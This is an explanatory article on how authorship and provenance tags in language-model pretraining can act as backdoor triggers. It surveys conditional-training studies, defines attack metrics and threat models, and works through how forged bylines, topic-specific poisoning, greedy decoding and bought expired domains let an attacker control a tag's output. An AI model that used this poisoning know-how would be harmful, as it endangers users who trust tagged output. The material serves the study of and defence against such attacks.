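# Authorship and provenance tags as backdoor triggers in language models conditioned on metadata

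## Models that read a source label, and what a backdoor is

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers train it on a huge collection of documents, most of them copied from the public web. The model usually receives only the text of each document, but some developers also put a label in front, called a metadata tag, giving the document's source, author, date or quality. After training, a user can start a prompt with the same tag to get that kind of text. For example, an encyclopaedia's tag produces encyclopaedic prose.

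A tag affects a model's output because of the training documents that carried it, and nearly anyone can publish a document on the web. An attacker could publish a few hundred malicious texts under one author's name, hoping that the model will later produce malicious text when it sees that name and behave normally otherwise. Security researchers call this kind of hidden behavior a backdoor.

### Tokens, pretraining and post-training

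Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and each has a number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives an example from a model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, where the phrase "Quartz ledger:" is split into the four tokens "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon.

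Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every entry in the vocabulary as the next token. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) writes this as a distribution over the token $t_i$ given all the tokens before it. To generate text, the software picks a token from that distribution, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole text $x$ of $n$ tokens is the product of the single steps:

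$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that the token which actually came next in the document gets a higher probability.

Most of this happens in pretraining, on large amounts of web text. The Chinese company StepFun used 17.2 trillion tokens for the model it describes in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026). In post-training, which comes afterwards, developers use sample conversations and judgements of the model's answers to turn a general text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) put post-training at the final 1% of training tokens.

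### Learning the text given the tag

Ordinary pretraining teaches a model $p(x)$, the probability of a text, while conditional training teaches it $p(x\mid c)$, the probability of a text given a tag $c$. In practice, the tag goes before the text, so the model has it in context for every later prediction. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi et al., 2023) uses the term "conditional training" for training on text marked with preference scores. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig et al., 2025), whose tags were web domains, uses "conditional inference" for putting a tag in the prompt after training.

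Castillo and colleagues explain the difference with a corpus that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. Without a tag, the model has to infer the source $f$ from the text so far, and its prediction is an average over the possible sources:

$$p(x_t\mid \text{context})=\sum_{f}p(x_t\mid \text{context},f)\;p(f\mid \text{context})$$

For example, suppose a slang word has a 2% chance of coming next on Wikipedia and a 20% chance on Reddit. If the context so far has a 90% chance of being from Wikipedia and a 10% chance of being from Reddit, the word's probability is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20%, or 3.8%. If a few chatty sentences lower the chance of Wikipedia to 30%, the word's probability rises to 14.6%. Whoever writes the context can therefore control the model's estimate of the source. With a Wikipedia tag, the source no longer has to be estimated from the context, and the word stays at 2% however chatty the context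 becomes.

Castillo and colleagues present this case as a simplified model. A tag at the front of an ordinary prompt is just more text, and the architecture does not guarantee that it will outweigh a thousand words that conflict with it. Their own model instead has a separate input channel for control signals, which the text cannot overwrite.

### One document, three tags

A newspaper article might contain the sentence "The bridge reopened on Monday after eleven weeks of repairs." A developer could label that sentence in any of these ways.

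| Kind of tag | What precedes the sentence | How the vocabulary represents it |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved token | A special entry that the developer has set aside for regional newspapers | One token with its own number |
| Byline | By Maren Oduya, transport correspondent | Several ordinary tokens |
| URL | URL: northshore-courier.example | Several ordinary tokens |

A reserved token exists only because a developer added it. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) uses two such tokens to mark good and bad text, and notes that adding them to a pretrained model means extending its vocabulary. Ordinary text is not supposed to produce a reserved token, even if somebody types its name. Bylines and URLs are natural-language tags, made of the same characters as the rest of the text. They also appear inside documents, in quotations, links and reference lists.

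### Where the practice comes from

In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) at Salesforce trained a language model with 1.63 billion parameters, the largest publicly released at the time. They used 140 gigabytes of text that included Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg books, Amazon reviews and posts from 45 sections of Reddit. Each training sequence began with a "control code", a tag for its domain. Changing the code changed how the model continued the same opening words. After "A knife", the model wrote a scene with a scream and a spider when given the code for horror stories, and a satisfied customer's review with a rating of 4.0 when given the code for reviews.

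Keskar and colleagues put the full URL at the start of each page in one part of the data, which was collected from web links. Users could then prompt the model with made-up URLs. Given three invented CNN addresses about a US president meeting a British prime minister, identical except for the year, the model wrote about Bush for 2007, Obama for 2014 and Trump for 2018. The 2007 article is dated September and has Bush meeting Tony Blair, who had left office in June. So the tag moved the text to roughly the right period without making it accurate. Keskar and colleagues state that the model learns correlations between domains and statements but does not learn which statements are true.

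They also used the model in reverse, to find which domain code made a given sentence most probable. Small edits could change the answer; removing the full stop from "Global warming is a lie." changed which Reddit section ranked first.

StepFun now uses the practice at much larger scale. It attached a readable string with content type, language, domain and source to the training examples of Step 3.5 Flash, which has 196 billion parameters. For news text, *MAPLE* (2026) reports that keeping provenance during pretraining has a modest but consistent benefit beyond that of supplying it in the prompt. The URL probably provides most of the useful information, since it contains country codes and identifies the outlet. Developers therefore have a reason unrelated to safety to keep URLs in the data.

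### Why safety researchers want tags

Post-training comes late and controls a model's behavior fairly superficially. Castillo and colleagues note that adversarial prompts keep getting around it and that further training can weaken it, even on a harmless task. A tag used throughout pretraining might control the model more reliably. In *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, one forum writer lowered their estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe because of tags that mark text as good or bad.

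In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat a pretrained model as a predictor of whatever its data collection would have picked up. A prompt then works like an observation that a document with this opening was collected, and the model predicts the rest. They gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend), and the model wrote that no single solution exists. When they labelled the same title as a technical report from ARC, an AI safety research group, the model wrote a report that claimed to present the solution. The report contained no real solution, but the source label had changed what kind of document the model produced.

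A user who asks a model for superhuman work may get its best guess at what a misaligned AI would write, possibly to manipulate its readers, even if no such AI exists. This can happen because the quality of a work is evidence of who produced it. An exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly had human players in 1990, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from a computer. The same inference applies to research. Suppose a model assigns a one-in-a-million chance that a hostile superintelligent AI already exists and would forge a complete alignment solution, and a one-in-a-hundred-million chance that human researchers publish one this year. Given a document that contains such a solution, the AI is about 100 times more likely than human researchers to be the author. The numbers are invented, but the structure of the argument comes from Hubinger and colleagues.

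Hubinger and colleagues propose asking for the most useful work that humans would plausibly produce, and choosing prompts that make human authorship likely. The argument holds only to the extent that real models behave like predictors. They find this plausible for pretrained models and less certain after reinforcement learning. Their evidence that models guess at authorship is thin. GPT-3.5 attributed an article it had just generated to "an AI writer", but they concede that its fine-tuning may have biased the answer.

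Metadata can help with this kind of prompting. If every training document carries its date and URL, a user can ask for a post on a particular research forum on a particular day, and the model is less likely to treat the text as a parody or an artificial prompt. The suggested format is a hybrid in which a reserved token opens a block and the URL and date follow in ordinary characters. The block has only those two fields, but adding one for a trusted human author would be a small extension.

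Hubinger and colleagues also point out that a tag is one more observation, which somebody could have faked or mislabelled. They want developers to commit to training only on metadata that is as genuine as possible, and to make that commitment obvious to the model. They think a false tag in a prompt should do no harm as long as no false tag appeared in training. They had in mind a model that discounts tags that may be false, but an attacker who forges trusted tags in the training data also breaks the condition that training contain no false tags. The most exposed users are those who use a trusted tag because they cannot check the model's output themselves.

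### Backdoor, trigger and payload

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The payload is the behaviour or text that the trigger activates.

In an invented example, a developer trains a model on recipes, each with its byline. The data contain 700 genuine recipes by a columnist called Tomas Verrick. An attacker publishes 300 more under Verrick's name, every one of which recommends a fictitious brand, Corvell salt. These 300 are the poisoned documents, and the tag's poisoned share is 30%, their fraction of all documents with that byline. After training, the developer tries 200 prompts of each kind.

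| Prompt opens with | Normal recipe | Recipe recommends Corvell | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| By Tomas Verrick | 16 | 184 | Attack success rate: 92% |
| By Thomas Merrick | 190 | 10 | Near-trigger accuracy: 95% |
| No byline | 199 | 1 | Clean accuracy: 99.5% |

Attack success rate is the fraction of test prompts containing the trigger for which the model produces the payload. Near-trigger accuracy is the fraction of prompts containing a similar but different string for which the model behaves normally. Clean accuracy is the same measure for prompts with neither the trigger nor a similar string. The single Corvell recipe in the last row is an example of leakage, which is poisoned content that appears when the tag is absent.

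Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, used these three measures to evaluate a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German. An attacker wants all three to be high, because a model that recommended Corvell in every recipe would have a perfect attack success rate, but its owner would notice within minutes. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) uses the broader term "clean performance" for how well a model does without the trigger, since many tasks have no single right answer to score.

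Success rates from different experiments are often not comparable. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran each prompt 32 times, and their headline figures count a success if the payload appeared at least once. They chose this measure because a deployed system encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. A payload with a 5% chance of appearing on each independent run would score about 81% by this measure.

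### What the attacker can do

Hu and colleagues also give the clearest statement of the threat model, which defines what an attacker can and cannot do. Their attacker can only add documents to the pretraining corpus, with arbitrary content and up to 0.1% of the corpus's tokens. The attacker cannot see or change the architecture, the tokenizer, the training code or the rest of the data, and does not know how the developer will set up the finished model. The poisoned documents appear at random positions in training. Souly and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter a fixed number of training examples, and they extend this to the smaller datasets used later in training, which contractors often supply. Both groups leave out insiders who edit the weights directly, who are much more powerful attackers but much rarer than people who can publish a web page.

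A backdoor also needs someone to supply the trigger once the model is in use. Hu and colleagues distinguish rare strings, which the attacker has to plant where the model will read them, from ordinary strings that appear without the attacker's help, such as file paths containing a company's name. Bylines and URL tags are ordinary strings in this sense, because users type them to get the kind of text those tags label. A reserved token almost never occurs in ordinary text, but the developer's software may put it in every prompt.

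A backdoor that uses tags also depends on an assumption about who attaches the label to the document. A byline is part of the text, so the attacker can write it. A URL comes from the crawler that fetched the page, so an attacker who wants a particular domain has to get text published there. The developer's software assigns a reserved token using a list of sources or an automatic classifier, so an attacker who can only add documents has to get the software to assign them the intended label.

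## What a model learns from a tag placed before a document

If a tag regularly comes before a certain kind of text in training, the model learns to give that kind of text a higher probability after that tag. This happens even if the tag is never explained and means nothing outside the training data.

There is a limit to how much a tag can help. For a tag $c$ and a document $x$, Bayes' rule gives

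$$\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x)}=\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c)}\le\frac{1}{p(c)}$$

In the web corpus that Gao and colleagues used, English Wikipedia supplied 0.256% of the documents. The Wikipedia tag can therefore make an article at most about 390 times as probable as it would be without the tag. Spread over an article of 1,000 tokens, that raises the probability of each token by only 0.6% on average. Most of the improvement should fall on the opening words, before the source is clear from the text. Castillo and colleagues similarly point out that a control signal helps only to the extent that it adds information missing from the preceding text. A tag should therefore matter most at the start of a short prompt, where people put it.

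### A token that separates facts from junk

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, university, employer and a few other facts. They then measured how many bits of this knowledge a model stored per parameter. When the model saw each fact 100 times, it stored about one bit per parameter.

They then diluted the data so that one-eighth of the tokens came from the useful biographies. The rest came from biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn much about them. The model still trained on every useful fact 100 times, but it stored up to 20 times less of the useful knowledge. Longer training helped slowly. Even after 1,000 exposures to each useful fact, the model stored 1.3 times less than it had after 100 exposures without the other biographies.

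Putting one special token in front of every useful biography reduced the 20-fold drop to a twofold one, and eliminated it after 300 viewings. The reserved token had no meaning of its own, and the model learned from the data alone to store the text after it. Marking the junk instead also worked, so the token did not have to indicate quality. Allen-Zhu and Li predicted that domain names would have the same effect on real web pages, but their own data had only two sources, which were perfectly separated.

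### MeCo: tags for most of training, then none

Gao and colleagues tested domain names on real web pages. They call their method MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown", and it works as follows:

1. Take the domain from the page's address. For the Wikipedia article on Bill Gates, this gives en.wikipedia.org.
2. Write it in a fixed template, which consists of "URL:", the domain and a blank line, and put the document after it.
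3. Train on these tagged documents for the first 90% of training.
4. Train on documents without tags for the last 10%, which is the cooldown. The learning rate continues on the same schedule, so this is the end of the same training run and not a new one.

During the tagged stage, the model reads the tag but does not have to predict it. The loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces, counts only the $n$ tokens of the document:

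$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t\mid c,x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

In early trials, Gao and colleagues found that training on the tag's tokens as well as the document's slightly hurt performance. StepFun trained *Step 3.5 Flash* to predict both for about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, then kept the tag in the context but excluded it from the loss. StepFun reasoned that the model had by then learned how to use tags, so the rest of its training could focus entirely on the documents.

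The main MeCo experiment used a model with 1.6 billion parameters and 160 billion tokens from DCLM, a filtered collection of web pages. On ten tests of knowledge and reasoning, MeCo averaged 56.7 and ordinary training on the same amount of data averaged 55.7. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so MeCo matched that score with 33% less data. The gain was 0.2 points for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.6 for models with 3 billion and 8 billion. On two other web corpora, the gain was 1.1 points for C4 and 0.8 for RefinedWeb.

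These are small gains from single training runs. Gao and colleagues estimated the noise by repeating the last 10% of ordinary training on three different sets of data, which gave a standard deviation of 0.1 points. This estimate leaves out variation from the first 90%, so the true noise is probably larger.

The cooldown was necessary. A model that saw tags throughout training came to depend on them. When tested without tags, it averaged only 50.3, and it scored 37.2 on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, compared with 64.8 for the ordinary model. Leaving 10% of documents untagged from the start avoided most of this damage and gave an average of 56.4, slightly below the 56.7 from saving the untagged documents for the end.

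### Steering with real and invented domains

Gao and colleagues checked whether tags still worked after the cooldown by putting domains in front of test questions. In one experiment, they used two real sites, the anonymous forum 4chan and the trivia site Fact Monster, and gave the model no solved examples. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Domain in the prompt | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
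|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| boards.4chan.org | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| www.factmonster.com | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

On CommonsenseQA, the scores with the two domains differ by 7.3 points. The trivia domain raised the score by 6.2 points, and the 4chan domain lowered it by 1.1. With about 1,000 questions in the test, a one-point difference could easily be chance. But the 4chan domain lowered all four scores and the trivia domain raised all four, which is harder to attribute to chance.

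By this point, the model had trained on 16 billion tokens with no tags in the template. That was enough to make it work normally without tags, but it did not remove the tags' effect.

Gao and colleagues made up a domain for each kind of test, such as factquizmaster.com for OpenBookQA and socialskillsassessment.com for questions about social situations. They did not try alternative names to see which scored best. With these domains in the prompt, the MeCo model's average score rose from 56.7 to 57.2, while the ordinary model's rose from 55.7 to 55.8. Because the domains were invented, the model can't have learned from training documents what factquizmaster.com publishes. The effect presumably comes from the words in the name and a general tendency to use whatever follows "URL:". A readable tag can therefore affect a model's output even if the model was never trained on that exact tag.

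A readable tag also has some effect on a model trained without tags, since domains and place names occur in ordinary text. Gao and colleagues had both of their models write 4,096 passages after the English Wikipedia domain and scored the passages for toxicity. The domain reduced toxicity in both models, but more in the MeCo model.

*MAPLE* provides a cleaner comparison between models trained with and without tags. Each model answered questions such as which agency publishes census figures, once with a tag for one country and once with a tag for another. It passed a pair if its preference moved towards the right answer both times. At 3 billion parameters, the model trained without tags passed on 21.36% of the pairs, and the model trained with them passed on 24.13%. At 1 billion parameters, the figures were 6.04% and 7.78%. On this test, then, most of the effect came from the model's existing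 understanding of the country's name, and training with tags added two or three points. Because the tag already has a meaning, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of pairing tags with documents, and a meaningless string would be a better test of that.

### Random strings and rare domains

Gao and colleagues replaced every domain with a random string, such as 7dsjuj3a-olp0. All pages from one site still shared a string, but the string didn't indicate what kind of site it was. They compared these strings with several other kinds of tag. For each kind, they trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens, ending with a cooldown.

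| Tag during training | Average over ten tests |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| Domain | 56.7 |
| Full address of the page | 56.8 |
| Only the ending, such as "org" | 56.2 |
| Random string for each domain | 56.7 |
| Topic written by another model | 56.6 |
| Domain if in the most frequent 0.2%, otherwise "unknown" | 56.4 |
| Domain if in the most frequent 2%, otherwise "unknown" | 56.3 |

The random strings did exactly as well as the readable domains. Gao and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from grouping documents that belong together, and that the group's name does not need to be meaningful to the model.

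This result matters for backdoors, but only as indirect evidence about control. Training with random strings improved the model's general performance as much as training with real domains did, which indicates that it learned something from the strings. But the scores come from prompts without tags, so they do not measure how much one of those strings would change the output if someone put it in a prompt.

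The last two rows of the table concern how often a domain has to occur. The most frequent 0.2% of domains had more than roughly 1,000 documents each and together covered 41.6% of the data. The most frequent 2% had more than 100 documents each and covered 65.1%. The other 98% had about 100 documents or fewer each, so in most of them an attacker with a few hundred documents could outnumber the genuine ones.

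Labelling only the frequent domains lowered the score by 0.3 or 0.4 points compared with labelling all of them. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model also learns from rare domains. The differences support this, but they are small, and adding names for another quarter of the data did not bring the score any closer to 56.7. The same figures give developers an estimate of how many points they would lose by merging rare domains as a defence.

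Gao and colleagues do not know why tags help. One of their two hypotheses is that the model identifies which sources are useful and learns more from them, as Allen-Zhu and Li had proposed. The other is that the tags only help it organise a large and mixed collection of text, without regard to quality.

### Which tags help, and where they go

The benefits have not been easy to reproduce. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. They marked the beginning and end of the tag with two reserved tokens and wrote the tag itself in ordinary characters, which is close to the hybrid format Hubinger and colleagues suggested. They left the space between the markers empty in 10% of the data throughout training, instead of using a cooldown.

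A model trained with full URLs needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. But this held only when the prompt contained five solved examples, where the average score rose from 46.7 to 47.8. Without examples, the scores were 46.7 and 46.9. Tags for quality or for topic and format did not help, and combining them with URLs cancelled the gain. When Fan and colleagues ran MeCo on their data, it scored no better than ordinary training. They suggest that differences in data, models and test software could explain this.

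The same tags gave quite different results for steering. Fan and colleagues ran each prompt with and without the tag and exaggerated the difference between the two predictions. If $s_{\varnothing}$ is the model's raw score for a possible next token without the tag, and $s_c$ is its score with the tag, they used

$$s=s_{\varnothing}+\gamma\,(s_c-s_{\varnothing})$$

A $\gamma$ of 0 ignores the tag, 1 uses it at normal strength, and higher values amplify it. When the model was given a tag for health articles with $\gamma$ at 1.5, another language model rated its continuations of 50 medical prompts at 9.07 out of 10, compared with 8.01 without the tag. The same procedure did not help a model trained without tags, whose rating went from 7.75 to 7.66. At normal strength, the health tag raised the rating only to 8.26, and a similar tag made no clear difference on history prompts until it was amplified.

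At higher values of $\gamma$, the tag could override the facts. Fan and colleagues asked the model why Julius Caesar was assassinated, under a tag for a fashion and beauty blog. With $\gamma$ at 2, the model's answer was "his taste in makeup", and at 4 it was that he wore too much jewellery. These topic tags had not made training any faster, so a tag's effect on test scores is a poor guide to how much it controls the output. A developer who amplifies a trusted tag in this way would also amplify anything an attacker had attached to it.

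A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), changed the conclusion about which tags help training. It kept the same model size and data but made the tags more detailed. A quality score with three possible values had left the average at 46.6, about the same as the 46.7 from ordinary training. A score at least ten times finer raised it to 47.3. Free-form topic labels also reached 47.3, while labels from a fixed set of 576 combinations stayed at 46.7. Full URLs were still best, at 47.7. Tags seem to help when they pick out a narrow group of documents.

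They also split the address into parts. The domain alone gave 47.2 and the path after it gave 46.9, so each added something that the other did not. Training on the opening "https://" gave 46.6, which is no help, yet most of the model's attention went to that part. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, and the first tokens of a text often receive a lot of it whether or not they are informative. Anyone looking for a suspicious tag by checking which tokens receive the most attention could easily pick the wrong ones.

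Fan and colleagues also put some tags after the document and trained the model to predict them. Free-form topics gave 47.3 in this position as well, but addresses fell to 46.8. A language model reads from left to right, so a tag at the end cannot affect the prediction of the text before it. Predicting the tag trains the model to recognise a source from the text. Only a tag at the start gives an attacker a trigger, because it trains the model to write like that source.

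One of their controls makes the random-string result harder to interpret. They placed the same five new reserved tokens before 90% of all sequences. These tokens contained no information about any document, yet the average still rose to 47.1. The model had begun to use them differently depending on the quality of the text that followed. Part of a tag's benefit may therefore not depend on what it is paired with. Full addresses did better than the five reserved tokens, so pairing probably accounts for the rest.

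*Beyond URLs* also trained small classifiers that used a language model's internal state to identify which of 13 writers wrote each of 2,157 Guardian articles. In a middle layer, the classifiers worked better for models trained with addresses or detailed topics than for the ordinary model. None of the tags named an author, but the tagged models had picked up more about writing style because they had seen which documents belonged together.

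### Meaningless symbols and short prompts

Artificial languages allow a more exact test, because the researcher knows what the tag determines. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, generated sequences by starting from one symbol and replacing each symbol with two or three others, five times. Each of the five levels had two possible sets of replacement rules, which makes 32 grammars. The tag was a row of symbols recording which set was used at each level.

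The researchers trained four kinds of model, with tags that revealed none, one, three or all five levels. Half of the training sequences had the tag, and the rest had blank symbols in its place. The researchers then gave each model the untagged beginning of a sequence and measured how often it completed the sequence grammatically.

| Levels revealed by the tag in training | Prompt of 5 symbols | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
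|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| 1 | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| 3 | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

The models trained with detailed tags failed almost completely when the prompt had only five symbols. With longer prompts they caught up, and the model with three levels did slightly better than the one trained without tags. This fits *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, which found that URLs helped only when the prompt contained examples.

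Higuchi and colleagues explain this as an average over possible sources, as in the earlier Wikipedia and Reddit example. Training with tags makes it easier for the model to learn how to continue a text once the source is known, but makes it worse at inferring the source from the text. That inference is easy only when the prompt is long. In support of this, a classifier predicting the grammar from the model's internal state after five symbols did about as well as chance if the model had trained with three or five levels of tags.

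This account is incomplete, because models that guess the source so badly from short prompts should also make worse predictions at that point. Yet at position five, the average loss was 0.8867 without tags in training and 0.8866 with all five levels. Higuchi and colleagues report this result but do not explain it. One possible explanation, which they did not test, is that small errors add up over a whole generated sequence without showing in the average loss.

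When the researchers did supply the tag, the models that had trained with it predicted the text much better. This is the most direct evidence here that a tag needs no prior meaning to work, because the symbols were arbitrary and the models could have learned what they stood for only from the sequences that followed them. A tag that changes a model's predictions also changes what it writes, so consistent pairing alone can give an arbitrary string control over the output. None of these studies involved an attacker, but an attacker could use the same training procedure, because the loss depends only on which text follows which tag.

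## How a poisoned pairing turns a tag into a trigger

Without a tag in the prompt, a model's prediction is an average over possible sources, as in the Wikipedia and Reddit example from Castillo and colleagues. For a prompt $u$, a continuation $x$ and sources $f$, the average is

$$p(x\mid u)=\sum_f p(x\mid u,f)\;p(f\mid u)$$

A tag supplies $f$, which leaves only $p(x\mid u,f)$.

Suppose an attacker publishes 250 recipes under the made-up byline Ines Tarrow, all recommending Corvell salt, and they end up in a training corpus of 100 million documents. No genuine document has that byline. If a prompt gives no clue to its source or subject, the model gives the poisoned recipes a probability of 0.00025%. If the prompt includes "By Ines Tarrow", the model predicts only from documents with that byline, so the probability of the poisoned recipes rises to 100%.

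That is a 400,000-fold increase, the largest possible for a tag this rare. Rarer tags can therefore have stronger effects, and their documents are also harder to notice when nobody uses the tag.

### A trigger is an ordinary feature

A developer who puts Wikipedia's tag in a prompt to get encyclopaedic prose relies on the same effect. Useful tags and backdoor triggers are learned through the same mechanism and differ only in the documents paired with them during training.

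Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, without assumptions about the data, a backdoor trigger can't be distinguished from a feature that was there naturally. Working with image classifiers, they pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the trained classifier towards answering "cat". They also found that, with the original ImageNet data, a small picture of a tennis ball was enough to make a classifier answer "tennis ball", even though nobody had planted that trigger.

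Language models can also acquire a trigger without an attacker. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, fine-tuned three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. In training, the note "(Reward: 5)" appeared beside every correct option and "(Reward: 0)" beside every wrong one. The models trained only on correct answers. But when the researchers moved the high reward to a wrong option, the models chose that option on 97% to 100% of the questions. Models trained without the notes did so on only 12% to 16%.

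The notes didn't need to mean anything; the nonsense word "Florp" worked as well as "Reward". Without any notes, the fine-tuned models still answered 72% to 78% of the questions correctly on average, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. A note beside an answer differs slightly from a tag in front of a document, but in both cases the model learns to rely on whatever consistently predicts the text.

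### The poisoned share

Most tags that an attacker might want to use already have genuine documents behind them. If $k$ poisoned and $m$ clean documents carry a tag, its poisoned share is

$$s=\frac{k}{k+m}$$

The model's prediction given the tag is a mixture of the two kinds of document, where $b$ is the distribution of the poisoned text and $g$ that of the genuine text:

$$p(x\mid f)=s\,b(x)+(1-s)\,g(x)$$

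With 250 poisoned documents, the share falls quickly as the number of clean ones grows.

| Clean documents with the tag | Poisoned share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 100 | 71% |
| 1,000 | 20% |
| 100,000 | 0.25% |

Most domains in the corpus that Gao and colleagues used belong near the top of this table, but Wikipedia is at the other extreme. In a corpus of 100 million documents with the same proportion of Wikipedia articles, 256,000 clean documents would carry the Wikipedia tag, and only 0.1% of all documents with that tag would be poisoned.

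The formula does not include the size of the whole corpus, so doubling the corpus by adding other sources leaves every share in the table unchanged. Jia and Wu have weak evidence for this. When only about 1% of the training questions had notes, a misleading note still reduced accuracy below that of models trained without notes. But these were single runs, and the test sets differed in size.

The formula counts documents rather than tokens because the tag comes at the start, and each document has one beginning however long it is. With a share of 20%, about 20 out of 100 continuations would contain the payload and 80 would be normal, rather than each being one-fifth malicious. This is because the first few words the model writes are evidence about which kind of document this is. If Corvell salt appears in the first line, the rest will probably follow the poisoned recipes.

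### A well-known author on an unfamiliar topic

A prompt usually contains more than a tag, and the model conditions on all of it. The relevant share is then the one among documents that match both the tag and the topic $t$:

$$s_t=\frac{k_t}{k_t+m_t}$$

Suppose a columnist has written 5,000 articles, 20 of them about beekeeping. An attacker adds 250 forged articles about beekeeping under the columnist's name. The forgeries make up 4.8% of all articles with that byline, but 93% (250 of 270) of those about beekeeping.

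Updating the odds gives the same result. Given only the byline, the odds that a document is poisoned are 250 to 5,000, or 1 to 20. Every poisoned article is about beekeeping, but only 0.4% of the genuine ones are, so learning that an article is about beekeeping multiplies the odds by 250. The odds are then 12.5 to 1, a probability of about 93%.

The trigger for this backdoor is the combination of the columnist's name and the topic, and neither would look dangerous if tested separately. If other writers have contributed 50,000 articles on beekeeping, the poisoned articles make up only 0.5% of those matching a prompt about bees without the byline. Testing the columnist's name on politics and sport would also show nothing unusual, because the poisoned articles are not about those subjects. The columnist's thousands of genuine articles therefore offer little protection on a subject the columnist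 has hardly touched.

### How real models depart from the formula

These shares describe an ideal predictor that has learned the statistics of its training data perfectly. For such a predictor, a single poisoned document behind an otherwise unused tag would be enough, but real models need more. Souly and colleagues failed to plant a backdoor with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded with 250. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data.

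A tag that is only sometimes paired with the trained behavior may also have less effect than the share of paired examples suggests. Jia and Wu varied how often the note's high reward marked the correct option in training, while keeping every training answer correct. On a set of school mathematics problems, the models' tendency to follow a misleading note stayed low at first as the note's reliability in training rose, then climbed steeply. It reached its midpoint when the note had been right in roughly 86% to 94% of the training examples. On science questions, one model followed a misleading note 5.3% of the time after training with 50% reliability and 94.6% after training with 100%.

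Those models could also find the answer by solving the question, so a note that was often wrong was of little use. The wording of a prompt may similarly limit the effect of a document's tag, since an informative prompt leaves less for the tag to help predict. Jia and Wu suggest that models may favour the note once it is reliable because following it is simpler than solving the question, but they did not test this.

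The way the software picks tokens can have the opposite effect. If it always takes the most probable token, poisoning 20% of the documents might produce the payload every time. Suppose all the poisoned documents open with the same word, while the genuine ones open in many different ways, none with a probability above 10%. The payload's first word is then the most probable, so the software picks it and the model continues with the payload. An attacker who poisons a minority of the documents could still control the output if the poisoned documents resemble one another more than the genuine ones do.

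### Typing a name and owning a source

The examples so far assume that the false pairing already exists. An attacker can create one by typing somebody's name into a document or by controlling a source that the developer's software then labels truthfully.

An attacker can type a forged byline without access to the author or the publisher, but this puts the tag in the body of the document. If the developer also attaches URLs, the genuine address of the attacker's page comes before the forged byline in the training text. MeCo leaves its URL tags out of the loss but includes the body, so the model learns to predict the forged name as well as the text that follows it. A cooldown wouldn't remove the byline, since it only omits the tags that the developer's software added.

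Some software may fill in an author tag by copying the name from the page. An attacker who types a byline there can then choose the developer's label, because the software puts that name in the position reserved for genuine tags.

Controlling a source is harder, but the resulting tag is accurate. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows that it can also be inexpensive. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and users download the images later. If a domain on the list has expired, anyone can buy it and put different images at the old addresses. For $60, Carlini and colleagues could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two datasets with hundreds of millions of entries. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% of the images in each of the ten datasets they examined, and 0.79% in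 the most exposed.

Text corpora usually contain stored copies of pages, so a domain's new owner cannot change what a crawler has already collected. But they can publish more pages for the next crawl. These would have the same domain tag as the old pages, and the tag would be correct for both. The old pages count as clean, so they lower the share of documents with that tag that are poisoned.

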